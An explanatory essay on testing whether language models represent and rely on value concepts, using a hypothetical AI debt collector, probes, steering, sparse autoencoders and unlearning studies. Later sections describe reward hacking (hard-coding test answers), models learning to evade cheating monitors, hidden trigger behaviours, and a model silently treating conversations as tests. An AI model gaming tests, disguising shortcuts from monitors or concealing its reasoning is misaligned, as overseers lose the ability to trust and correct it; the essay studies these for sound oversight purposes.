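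Cadile's own random control suggests how different the texts were. In Phi-3, 100 random directions had an average AUROC of 0.50, as expected, but their standard deviation was 0.24. For two groups of 15 texts with no real difference, it should be about

√(31 / (12 × 15 × 15)) ≈ 0.11.

Many random directions therefore separated the two groups of texts quite well, with either one group or the other scoring higher. We would expect this if the groups differed greatly in many ways, and it makes a perfect score less impressive.

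Cadile also compared Phi-3's probe scores with human ratings of 12 completions and found a correlation of 0.71. All 12 scores were negative, with the empathic completions closer to zero. Cadile suggests that the probe may track the "absence of task focus" rather than empathy. The negative scores are weak evidence for this, because the zero point of a projection has no special meaning. The prompts are better evidence, because the direction runs from texts meant to express pursuit of the objective to texts meant to express care for people, so it should reflect both more care and less focus on the task.

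A third kind of text could separate the two. In it, the player stops collecting coins to admire the view, and nobody needs help. If this text scores as high as the one in which the player helps the victim, the probe is detecting lack of task focus. The equivalent for the debt collector is a letter in which the collector forgets to ask for the money.

The models' probes didn't agree with one another either. On the 12 completions, scores from Qwen's and Dolphin's own probes had correlations of −0.06 and 0.18 with the human ratings. Cadile attributes this to each model having its own internal coordinates. That would explain why a direction from Phi-3 can't be used in Qwen, but here each probe was applied to its own model's activations. If all three probes tracked empathy, they should have ranked the texts similarly. Twelve texts are too few to settle the matter, since the 95% confidence interval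 for Qwen's correlation runs from about −0.61 to 0.53.

The steering results were mixed. In the coin scenario, a negative push made Qwen put the mission first, and a positive push made it say it would help the victim. In a scenario about suicide, steering succeeded only 50% of the time for Qwen and Phi-3. Dolphin responded strongly to positive pushes, but negative ones produced empty replies, fragments of code or the word "move" repeated many times. The analysis should include these outputs because they show that the negative push damaged the model in general. Cadile measured coherence by counting keywords and looking for repetition, which could miss subtler damage. An earlier version of the experiment also left out the part of the context that creates pressure to show empathy. Cadile acknowledges that this error partly explains an initial finding that competing goals interfere with steering.

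This is useful evidence that models can distinguish helping someone from pursuing an objective that ignores them, but weaker evidence about what makes a model help. The need was missing from the task in the prompt, not from the models' training, and the models only described what the player would do. Cadile leaves tests of actual play to future work.

### Different names for the same push

Comparing a direction with random ones can show that it has an effect they lack, but not that the effect is the one its name suggests. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, tested whether steering vectors do what their names suggest, using two ethical theories. Kantian deontology judges an act by the rule it follows, and act utilitarianism judges it by the welfare it produces. For each theory, they built a vector from the difference between asking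 a model to apply the theory and asking it only for a decision with reasons. They scored every steered response for both theories from 0 to 1.

Asking for a theory in the prompt worked very well, shifting the balance between the two scores by 0.75 to 1 point. The Kantian and utilitarian vectors, however, had nearly the same effect as each other on both scores in all three models. A statistical test put the average difference below 1/12 of a point, the smallest difference that Xu and Sun considered useful. At the lower strength, between a fifth and more than half of the pairs gave identical responses.

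The reason becomes clear when the two vectors are split into a shared part s and a part d that distinguishes them:

v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d.

The distinguishing part made up only 5% to 8% of each vector's squared length. The shared part resembled an instruction to apply some ethical theory without specifying which one. When Xu and Sun used the same method for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, the vectors did push responses in different directions, so the method can detect a difference when there is one.

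*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* describes a similar pattern in 13 models and six moral systems. Each system has its own direction, but the directions lie in a small shared subspace for moral endorsement, and one can often substitute for another in interventions. A probe can therefore distinguish two moral concepts even though intervening on either has much the same effect. The subspace already exists in base models, and supervised fine-tuning reshapes it more than later preference training does. However, *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, 2026) found that probes for different ethical frameworks partly relied on the templates of the benchmark questions.

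For the collector, generosity is a natural alternative to mercy. The tester builds both vectors in the same way and checks whether the mercy vector makes the collector waive fees that debtors really owe, while the generosity vector has more effect on gifts and favours. If both vectors produce the same letters, the tester has found a direction for kindness or leniency. Subtracting one vector from the other removes what they share, but the resulting vector may have little effect. For the ethical theories, steering along the distinguishing direction achieved at most about 40% of the effect of prompting before response quality fell.

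### Facts about a debtor and preferences about the letter

Even if ablation shows that the collector uses the hardship direction, that direction could represent either a description ("this person lost a job") or an evaluation ("a lenient letter would be better here"). If the collector's preferences change, only an evaluative direction should change with them.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used this idea to study which tasks models prefer. They repeatedly offered a model two tasks, let it choose one to complete, and gave each task a score so that the scores best explained the choices. They then trained a linear probe to predict these scores from the model's activations. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B.

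Such a probe could predict a model's preferences just by recognising the content of a task, for example by detecting equations if the model likes mathematics. So Gilg and colleagues kept the tasks the same and changed the model's preferences by telling it to play an evil character. They used 500 harmful tasks, each matched with a harmless one on the same topic. Under the normal assistant persona, Gemma's probe scored the harmful tasks 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones. Under the evil persona, it scored them 1.15 points higher. A probe trained on a separate text encoder, which represents the content of a conversation, still scored the harmful tasks lower under the evil persona, but the gap shrank from 3.23 to 1.01. The wording of the persona prompt may therefore explain some of the change, but it doesn't readily explain the reversal.

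Steering strongly affected Gemma's choices. Gilg and colleagues added the direction to the first task's tokens and subtracted it from the second's. Changing the steering strength from -6% to +6% of the typical activation size raised the probability of choosing the first task from about 1% to 99%. Random directions had no effect. An earlier report of the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, found a shift of only about 17 percentage points, even though it used pairs where the model had no strong preference. It took its direction from layer 31, whereas the later study found that steering worked best around layer 23, so the layer probably explains part of the difference. In Qwen, where the probe was more accurate, the same methods produced no comparable effect.

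The direction seems to track whatever the current character favours. It doesn't represent moral goodness, since pushing along it made the evil character more evil and, in other tests, overrode refusals of harmful requests.

The same test can be applied to the debt collector. The tester gives the model one case file under two instructions, first to act as a ruthless creditor and then to act as an adviser at a debt charity. The "hardship" probe, which detects the job loss, should give the same reading both times because the facts haven't changed. A probe for how favourably the model regards an offer of instalments should give a higher reading when the model acts as the charity adviser. If the "hardship" reading also changes with the role, it reflects more than the fact of the job loss. Even if both probes behave as predicted, the result would apply only to preferences that the prompt created,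 so the tester would still need to find out what the model favours without an assigned role.

### Why successful steering doesn't show reliance

Steering along a direction can strongly affect a model's behaviour even if that direction plays no part in its ordinary decisions. Suppose the collector offers instalments whenever the component along some direction exceeds 10. The component averages 2 in files without a job loss and 4 in files with one, and never exceeds 6. It therefore never triggers an offer on real files, and setting it to its average changes no letters. But if the tester adds 10, the average file of either kind crosses the threshold and the collector offers instalments. It would be wrong to conclude from this that the collector relies on the direction when it handles real files.

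The push can also affect the letters in another way. Sofroniew and colleagues, cited by Gilg and colleagues, derived directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 from stories and found that these directions affect what the model generates. Steering with emotion concepts can even change how a model behaves on coding tasks. A hardship vector built from sad stories might therefore soften the collector's letters by triggering a general response to distress, even though the job losses in actual files, which clerks record in a few dry words, never trigger that response.

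Ha and colleagues measured how much a model's activations shift along their three empathy directions when a prompt changes its behaviour. They asked models to reply as different kinds of people, such as a cynical person or an engineer, which changed the empathy scores considerably. In Llama, the cynical persona lowered the score for acknowledging feelings by 0.55. On average, only about 3% of the squared size of the shift in activations from a neutral persona lay within the space spanned by the three directions. Adding these directions reliably raises the scores, but they don't account for most of what the personas changed. A persona changes much more than empathy, so most of the shift could be irrelevant to the scores, and the small component within that space might still matter.

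Ablation on ordinary case files comes closer to testing reliance, because it shows what happens to a difference the model already makes. It can mislead too if it forces activations into an unusual range. In Cadile's Phi-3 experiment, the 12 completions had components along the empathy direction between −24 and −10, with the empathic ones nearest to zero. Setting the component to zero is meant to remove the direction, but here it would push every completion further towards the empathic end than any of them had been. Setting it to the average avoids this problem. If the collector then stops treating people differently when they have lost their jobs, while its other letters stay the same and the controls have little effect, the tester has good reason to say it was using that information.

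## Interpreting a test that finds nothing

Suppose the hardship probe fails, getting only 22 of 40 held-out files right. Half the files are from people in hardship, so guessing would get about 20 right. A fairly strong encoding of hardship could easily produce this result, so the tester can't conclude from it that the collector doesn't encode hardship.

### What 22 out of 40 leaves open

The 95% Wilson interval for 22 out of 40 runs from 40% to 69%. To see what an accuracy of 69% would mean, suppose the probe's scores are normally distributed in both groups of files, with averages d standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between the averages then has an accuracy of

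Φ(d/2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. An accuracy of 69% corresponds to d = 1. The largest separation that Yu and colleagues measured for any moral foundation in a base model was 0.71, so a test this small could miss all of them.

The failure should change the tester's mind only a little. A probe that guesses gets at least 26 of 40 right about 4% of the time, so 26 is a reasonable threshold for success. A probe with a true accuracy of 65% falls short of that threshold 43% of the time. A failure therefore multiplies the odds that the model has such an encoding, rather than none, by 0.43/0.96, or about 0.45. If the tester was 90% confident beforehand, because the base model was trained on so much text about people losing their jobs, the odds fall from 9 to 1 to about 4 to 1, or 80%. If the test missed such an encoding only 5% of the time, the same failure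 would reduce the tester's confidence to 32%.

Reporting an upper bound on the probe's accuracy is more informative than reporting that the probe failed. Suppose a larger test gets 204 of 400 files right. The interval now runs from 46% to 56%, and the upper end corresponds to d = 0.3. The tester can write that a linear probe, fitted on 300 pairs and reading layer 16 at the last token of the file, separates these files with an accuracy of at most about 56%. The statement has to name the probe, the layer and the token, because a different choice might give much higher accuracy.

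### Why a probe can miss a concept

The probe may have had too few training cases to find the right direction. For a difference of means in D dimensions, with n training texts of each kind and equal noise in every dimension, the expected accuracy is about

Φ(d² / (2√(d² + 2D/n))).

If activations have D = 2,048 dimensions and the means for the two kinds of text are d = 2 standard deviations apart, a probe with the exact direction would be right 84% of the time. With 32 training texts of each kind, the expected accuracy is 57%, or about 23 of 40 files. It rises to 69% with 320 texts of each kind and 81% with 3,200. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the figures will differ. The tester can refit the probe on a quarter, half and all of the training data. If accuracy is still rising when all the data is used, the probe needs more.

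The probe may also read the wrong layer or token. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases of reward models. They used a tool, described below, that turns activations into text. The text from layers just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, but the text from two thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. The tester should therefore try every layer and several tokens.

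A linear probe can also miss information that is present in a non-linear form. Suppose the collector's activations record, along separate directions, whether a fee was owed and whether the lender charged it. The tester wants to know whether the charge matched the debt. It matched if both facts are true or both are false, and no straight line separates those two cases from the other two. A linear probe gets at most three of the four combinations right, and a difference of means does no better than guessing because both groups have the same average. A probe with hidden units can solve the problem, but it might do so by combining the two facts itself, so its success would show that the facts are present but not that the collector had combined them.

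A linear probe reads all the neurons at once, so it can still detect a concept spread over many of them, but a tester who examines or switches off neurons one by one can miss it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, the number was between 44 and 273, according to a Chinese news report on the work, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). A tester therefore learns little if switching off a dozen neurons leaves the collector's letters unchanged.

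The collector may also divide cases differently from the tester. Suppose it encodes public exposure, ridicule, neglect and forced performance along four perpendicular directions, and has no direction for humiliation in general. If each kind lies d standard deviations from respectful treatment, a single linear probe for k equally common kinds has an accuracy of

Φ(d / (2√k)).

With d = 2 and k = 4, a single probe for all four kinds of humiliation would reach 69% accuracy, while a probe for one kind alone would reach 84%. The remedy is to fit a separate probe for each kind and test it on the others. If each probe works only on its own kind, the tester should report that the collector encodes the kinds separately.

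Finally, a model may work something out only when the prompt calls for it. A collector writing a routine reminder might not compute whether a new baby and three unpaid weeks amount to hardship, but might if a clerk asked. The tester can add the question "Is this person in hardship?" and read the activations again. If the probe now succeeds, the model can work out the answer but may not do so when it writes letters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the same concern about asking a model afterwards whether a conversation was a test, because the question lets the model combine clues it may not have combined earlier.

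### Absent or unmeasurable

A positive control is a concept that the tester knows the model represents and that should be as hard to detect as hardship. If the method finds the control but not hardship, that is evidence that the model doesn't represent hardship. If it finds neither, the method can't measure hardship.

Jisun used this distinction to interpret the finding that steering didn't change the recognition score in the empathy experiments. In the first control, which was easy, the recognition classifier had to separate replies to emotional prompts from replies to neutral ones. It did this moderately well for Llama (d = 0.62) and Gemma (d = 0.67) but not at all for Qwen (d = 0.00). In the second control, which used 16 pairs of equally warm replies, it scored the more understanding reply higher in 11 pairs, which could easily be luck (p = 0.16). The classifier was also meant to use three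 levels of recognition, but it never chose the middle one in 617 held-out texts. Jisun therefore called the effect of adding the recognition direction "unmeasurable, not a clean null".

The test used only 16 pairs, so the interval for 11 out of 16 is wide (44% to 86%) and leaves open whether the classifier is sensitive enough. The ablation result in Gemma is easier to interpret because the score fell by 0.20, about the size of the 0.21 gap between emotional and neutral prompts that the classifier could detect.

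In general, a null result is evidence of absence only if the same method, with the same number of cases, has detected a known difference no larger than the one in question. A positive result doesn't need this control, since it already shows that the method can detect something, but it still needs the checks against simpler explanations.

For the collector, a suitable control might be whether the debtor recently moved house. The tester can question the model to confirm that it has this information. The sentences about moving should be as short as those about hardship, appear in the same part of the file and be as hard for a bag-of-words classifier to classify. If the probe scores 85% on moves and 51% on hardship, the failure to find hardship is informative. The tester can also measure the weakest linear encoding the test could have detected by adding a small artificial vector to half of the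 activations and repeating the whole analysis. The limit is the smallest vector that the probe finds in 80% of repetitions.

### Why a missing SAE feature is weak evidence

A tester might skip probes and search a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for a feature that responds to hardship. *Position* (2025) defines a feature as the activation of a single SAE unit and a concept by a natural-language description. The two need not match, because an SAE can spread hardship over several features, merge it with sadness or leave it out.

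It may leave hardship out because its training rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations with few features, which favours whatever changes the activations most. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, worked out the consequences in a simplified case without sparsity. Leaving out a direction with variance σ² adds σ² to the reconstruction error, but its cost to linear probes is

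(σ² / (σ² + c))²,

where c depends on the penalty on large probe weights. With c = 1, leaving out a direction with σ² = 100 adds ten times as much reconstruction error as leaving out one with σ² = 10. For probes, the costs are 0.98 and 0.83, so the weaker direction is almost as valuable. A concept like dignity could be easy for a probe to read and still be one of the first things that a compressed version of the activations omits.

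Deshpande then trained SAEs on GPT-2 small with an extra training term that favored preserving what linear probes could read. Across three pairs of training runs, this reduced the distortion of probe predictions by 10.6% to 11.4% without worsening reconstruction. Ordinary SAEs had therefore lost readable information that an SAE of the same size could have kept. But the extra term didn't make it easier to find a concept using only a few features, at least in the one Pythia model where Deshpande tested this.

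Standard SAEs, which compute all their features in a single step, also have a limited ability to extract concepts whose directions are similar, according to *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Mercy, generosity and forgiveness probably have similar directions. The concepts an SAE finds also depend on its training text. For the model that exploited reward-model biases, an SAE trained on generic text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of reward-model bias. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that earlier auditors had succeeded with an SAE trained on the same documents as the model. An SAE trained on web pages might likewise miss a distinction that matters mainly in debt files.

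Plain probes are the better default for a concept the tester has already chosen. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes on SAE features with ordinary baselines under scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and shifts between training and test data. The SAE probes sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of baseline methods gave no consistent improvement. SAEs are still useful for suggesting concepts the tester hadn't thought of.

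### Methods that need no concept in advance

Natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, also need no list of concepts, and they produce text that people can read directly. An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average of

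‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, because without this step the verbaliser produced nonsense. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbaliser for descriptions that allowed a better reconstruction, while the reconstructor learned from the same descriptions. The summaries alone typically let the NLA explain 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raised this to between 60% and 80%.

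Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model switched, which led the auditors to training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions also contained signs that the model was treating the conversation as a test in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten, the model never said in its answers that it might be in a test. The same signs appeared in two of 50 sampled real coding sessions (4%), both about designing evaluations. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the rate, as one would expect if the NLAs were measuring something real.

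NLA descriptions also often contain false claims about the text, although they usually get the general theme right. A description of a debt file might mention hardship just because hardship is a common theme in writing about debt. The tester should therefore compare how often descriptions mention hardship for matched files with and without a job loss, and give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. The verbaliser, itself a language model, might also infer something that the activation doesn't contain.

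If an NLA never mentions hardship, that is also only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. If hardship accounts for 0.1% of the variance in the activations, leaving it out lowers the explained variance by only about 0.001, so training does little to make the verbaliser include it. The model may also be unable to put some information into words. In the audit of the model that exploited reward-model biases, agents with NLAs could find the root cause without access to the training data, but *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) puts their success rate at only 12% to 15%. That was four to five times the rate of the baselines, yet most audits still missed a motive that researchers had deliberately trained into the model. NLAs are also impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, because they write hundreds of tokens about each activation.

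Comparing neurons before and after training can reveal behaviour that the test prompts never trigger. Shone and Dunlap gave an AI auditor 58 finetuned models with hidden behaviours. 凤凰网 reports that the auditor identified the behaviour in 40% of attempts from outputs alone, 61% when it could also steer along the main directions of change, and 75% when it could read the neurons as well. One model discussed Israeli food only if the year was 2027. No audit prompt mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared, but the auditor identified it in all three attempts when it could read the neurons.

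### Knowledge that training hides

Unlearning methods are meant to remove knowledge from a model, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. They are useful for testing null results because the model certainly had the knowledge beforehand. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

One study tested 23 unlearned models on 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. When the models had to choose A, B, C or D, some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. By this measure, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. The other nine may have lost the knowledge, or the new measure may also have missed it.

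The activations help explain the difference. In some models, text about cybersecurity triggered a disturbance that disrupted later computation. In others, the right answer seemed to form in the middle layers and then fall behind other answers near the output. For two of the methods, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought back some of the suppressed answers.

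Other experiments also suggest that a model can retain information that a test fails to find. In a controlled study described in Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), standard tests suggested that a model had forgotten something, but the results changed when researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers and found that most suppressed the representations of a class without deleting them. In *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026), ablating one French feature in Gemma 3 stopped the model from writing French but not from understanding it.

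A collector could be in a similar state if the lender penalised letters that mentioned a debtor's circumstances. The letters would stop mentioning job losses, and a probe near the output might fail, while the middle layers still carried the information. Retraining offers another check. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger finetuned unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten. Accuracy on other facts, which the models couldn't have deduced from the first set, recovered to 88% of its original level. The tester could likewise finetune the collector on a few examples of hardship from illness and see whether it starts to recognise hardship from layoffs. Giving the same finetuning to a comparison model that never learned about hardship would show how much of the improvement comes from the new examples themselves.

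### Models that lack the concept by design

Testers need both models that have a concept and models that certainly lack it to measure how often a test gives the wrong answer. Developers could try to produce models without the concept by filtering the training text or by using modular pretraining, which Anthropic presented in July 2026. Modular pretraining confines certain knowledge to modules that developers can switch on or off, so one network could provide both versions. But Anthropic has not tested its method, GRAM, at the scale of the largest models, and warns that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Mercy is probably even harder to separate, because it appears in novels, law and ordinary conversation. A filter that removed every trace of it would also remove much of what the model needs to understand people.

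Historical text has the same limitation. Books printed before 1900 don't mention modern credit scores, so researchers could use a model trained only on those books to measure how often a probe "finds" credit scores by mistake. The model couldn't provide the same check for mercy, because the books say a great deal about mercy and debtors' prisons.

It may be easier to add a concept than to remove one. The model that exploited reward-model biases had learned about them from synthetic documents describing a fictional research paper. A tester could invent a social custom, such as a rule about when a lender may speak to a debtor's family, and train 20 small models on documents that mention it and 20 on documents that don't. Suppose the probe finds the custom in 18 of the first group and one of the second. Finding nothing in another model would then multiply the odds that it encodes the custom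 by (2/20)/(19/20), or about 0.11, lowering a prior confidence of 90% to 49%. These figures would apply to hardship only if it were about as hard to detect as the invented custom, so the tester should vary how many documents mention the custom and how openly they describe it.

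## What a present or missing value concept means for oversight

The lender has to decide which letters to check, whether to retrain the collector and how far to trust its explanations. Those decisions depend on which of four results the tester reports.

| Result | Monitor that reads activations | Further training | Asking the model | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded and used | Can flag relevant cases, but not whether the model uses the information for or against the debtor | Can change how the information affects letters | May leave out what affected the letter | Compares the terms offered in matched cases |
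| Encoded but not used | Can flag cases that the letters ignore | Can build on what the model encodes; an instruction may be enough | May describe the hardship correctly and still ignore it | Decides the flagged cases |
| Not found by an adequate test | Has little or nothing to read | Has to teach the distinction first | Won't reveal the gap | Has to find the cases without the model's help |
| Not found by an inadequate test | Accuracy unknown | May target the wrong problem | Weak evidence | Covers the same cases as if the concept were missing |

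### Encoded and used

Suppose the probe detects job losses, and ablating the hardship direction removes most of the difference between letters to people with and without jobs. The lender can then run the probe on every case file and send the flagged files to staff. But the probe can't show whether the collector uses a job loss to help or exploit the debtor, so staff have to compare the terms in matched files.

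The collector's own explanation can't replace this comparison, because a collector could exploit a job loss and never mention it. Similarly, in the audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes treated a conversation as a test without saying so.

Researchers can also limit how strongly a direction affects the model. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, did this for reward hacking, which means earning a reward through a shortcut that the developers didn't intend. They gave a Qwen model programming tasks with deliberately wrong tests, so that it could pass only by cheating, for example by hard-coding the expected answers. It cheated on 27% of them. They then found a direction v separating passages where the model cheats from passages where it declines to, and capped the activations along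 it:

h − max(0, v · h − τ)v.

The cap changes an activation only when its component along v exceeds the limit τ. If τ is 12, a component of 15 falls to 12 and a component of 9 stays at 9. Caps of this kind reduced cheating to 3% or less without a significant loss of ability on ordinary tasks. The result comes from one model and a small set of transcripts. If a lender capped the hardship direction, the cap would weaken any leniency that depends on the job loss as well as any exploitation of it.

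### Encoded but not used

If the collector encodes the job loss but ablating that representation doesn't change its letters, the easiest remedy is an instruction. Meek and colleagues also added a list of principles against reward hacking to the prompt, and cheating fell from 27% to 2%, about as much as with the caps. They expect such instructions to weaken over long tasks. The lender could tell the collector to offer instalments to anyone who has lost a job, then check whether offers to those people rise.

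Reward hacking is the best-studied case of a model encoding something that its reward does not measure. A program that passes the tests by cheating earns the same reward as one that solves the problem, so the reward does not depend on honesty. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three benchmarks. This count is broad, since Goodfire's examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution, as well as more obvious cheating.

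Goodfire, an interpretability company, built a difference-of-means direction from simple synthetic code examples. To check what it meant, the researchers searched for the web text that activated it most strongly and found a passage about computers designed to do well only on speed tests and another about an image-translation system that hid information it would need later. Neither passage resembles the code examples, which is evidence that the direction reflects a general idea of gaming a measure. It could still respond to the topic of cheating as well as to cheating itself. According to Goodfire, probes for this signal caught cases that monitors reading the models' written reasoning had missed.

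*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured detection on 173,561 attempts by a smaller Qwen model to solve programming problems. It compared honest and dishonest attempts at the same problem, so a monitor couldn't succeed by recognising which problems invite cheating. On new problems, monitors that read only activations reached an average AUROC of up to 0.987. A classifier using simple features of the finished files reached 0.985, and a combination of the two reached 0.997. The combination caught 99% of shortcuts with false alarms on 1% of honest attempts.

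The activations therefore added fairly little to what the files already showed. Anyone can also read a letter, so a dignity monitor that uses activations should have to outperform a classifier that reads only the letter.

The labels mattered more than the choice of evidence. Some monitors learned only from shortcuts that had fooled the visible tests. When the model could edit the tests, these monitors often ranked failed attempts at cheating below honest work, with AUROCs of 0.13 to 0.65 for detecting any attempt. Monitors that learned from all attempts scored at least 0.96. The lender should likewise label a letter by how it treats the debtor rather than by whether the debtor complained.

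Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tested whether a monitor works on models it wasn't trained on. For each of the Falcon, Llama and Qwen models, they trained a monitor on two versions, one finetuned on ordinary instructions and the other on reward hacking, then applied it to versions finetuned on mixtures of the two. Measured against GPT-4o's judgments of the answers, the monitors had F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.95 on the mixtures. (F1 combines the share of cases caught with the share of alerts that are right, and 1 is perfect.) But Jiang and colleagues point out that the training labels recorded which version wrote a text, not whether the text contained reward hacking. The monitors may partly have learned to detect the finetuning.

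The reward-hacking signal seems to contribute to cheating rather than work as a warning against it. Weakening a warning should increase cheating, but Meek and colleagues' caps on the signal reduced it. Pushing the model towards the hacking direction also made characters in its short stories lie more often. "Used" therefore describes the signal better than "unused", although it doesn't favour honesty.

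The results carry over best to hardship, which the case file often states outright, and less well to dignity. A model has to find a weakness in the test to cheat, so cheating requires relevant information. The collector may not need any such calculation to write a humiliating letter, because it can copy the phrasing of harsh letters it has read. Cheating is also easier to label. Two language models agreed on whether an attempt contained a shortcut in 95.9% of the cases Jiang and colleagues compared, whereas people from different communities may disagree about what is humiliating. For mercy, the monitor would have to combine the response with whether the debtor owed the fee, which the reward-hacking experiments don't test.

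### Using a monitor as a penalty

The lender could also train the collector to avoid letters that a dignity probe flags. Jiang and colleagues tried this for cheating, with the reward

R − λψ,

where R is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 if it fails, ψ is the monitor's score from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. After ordinary reward training, 82% to 91% of the passing solutions cheated. With λ at 2 or 10, only 1% to 5% did, and honest passes rose from 5–8% of all attempts to 27–32%.

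A weak penalty failed because it left cheating with a higher reward than honest failure. With λ = 0.5, a shortcut scored 0.9 earns 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, while an honest failure earns 0. In that setting, 81% of passing solutions were still cheats. The lender faces the same problem in dollars. If a degrading letter brings in $60 more than a courteous one and the probe scores them 0.9 and 0.1, the penalty has to exceed 60/0.8 = $75 per point for the courteous letter to earn the higher reward.

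Training against a monitor can also teach the model to evade it. When Jiang and colleagues penalised cheating with a classifier based on word frequencies, the model learned to write shortcuts with few comments. After 240 steps, 339 of 344 shortcuts got past the classifier, and 46% of passing solutions used shortcuts. A monitor that read activations and wasn't used in that training still flagged 96% of the shortcuts. The activation monitors also remained accurate when the researchers used them as penalties, but the experiments lasted at most 360 steps and didn't include attacks designed to defeat them. Meek and colleagues advise against training on safety monitors at all, because capable models can learn to disguise their activations. A lender that trains on one anyway should keep a second monitor out of training to check the first.

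### Not found by an adequate test

Suppose the dignity probe fails, but the same method detects an equally difficult control with the same number of cases. An activation monitor is then close to useless for dignity, because it would have to rely on the distinction that the tester couldn't find.

A reward model built on the same base model may have the same gap. In a simple reward model, a last linear layer with weights w turns activations into a score. If m is the average difference between the activations of courteous and degrading letters, the average difference in score is

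w · m.

When m is close to zero, no reasonable w produces much difference. Training the whole reward model can change m, but only if its labels or other data favor a change. Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit leanings from their base models. This makes it plausible that a reward model would also lack a concept its base model lacks, but doesn't establish it, since inheriting a preference is different from lacking a concept.

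The collector's explanation won't reveal the gap either, because the same network writes it. If the collector doesn't distinguish humiliation from courtesy, it has no basis for reporting that it overlooked the difference. Asking "Did you respect her dignity?" supplies the word, and the collector can then give a fluent answer based on what people usually write about dignity. Questions are more useful when the tester reads the model's activations instead of its answer. In one method that Jiang and colleagues tested, the tester asks the model whether it responded truthfully, fills in "Yes" on its behalf and reads the activations. Such probes caught 91% to 93% of shortcuts at the same false-alarm rate of 1%, but they too work only if the activations represent the relevant concept.

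The lender can try to add a missing concept by collecting courteous and degrading letters, having people from several communities label them, and training both the collector and its reward model on the labeled letters. Researchers have used synthetic documents to teach a model about reward-model biases, so adding a concept through text is possible. The tester then has to repeat the probe and the ablation, since training may produce an encoding of the concept that doesn't affect the letters the collector writes.

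Outside reviewers are another remedy, and some evidence suggests that people can notice what models miss. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, asked six models and a group of lay people to identify the morally relevant facts in short scenarios. Other people then compared the answers in pairs. Four of the models did better than the lay people on published scenarios and none did worse, but three did worse on 12 new scenarios that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant detail. The weakest of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would win about 41% of comparisons with a lay answer. Professional philosophers did no better than lay people, which suggests that the lender's reviewers needn't be ethicists. However, the models are now old, and the comparison somewhat favoured people because the researchers selected the best of several human answers but used each model's first.

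Reviewers of a collector that lacks the concept can't rely on its alerts, so they have to read letters at random. If one letter in 1,000 humiliates its reader, they need to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such letter, since 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. The lender could reduce this burden by letting the collector choose only among letters that staff have approved, and by giving files that mention illness or bereavement to a person. A model that can't write its own letters has fewer ways to humiliate anyone, but no study covered here measures how much these restrictions help.

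### Not found by an inadequate test

If the test was too small or its positive control failed, the lender doesn't know whether a monitor would work. The lender should review letters as though the concept were missing, but not pay for retraining yet, because a larger test may show that the collector encodes dignity well and only needs an instruction.

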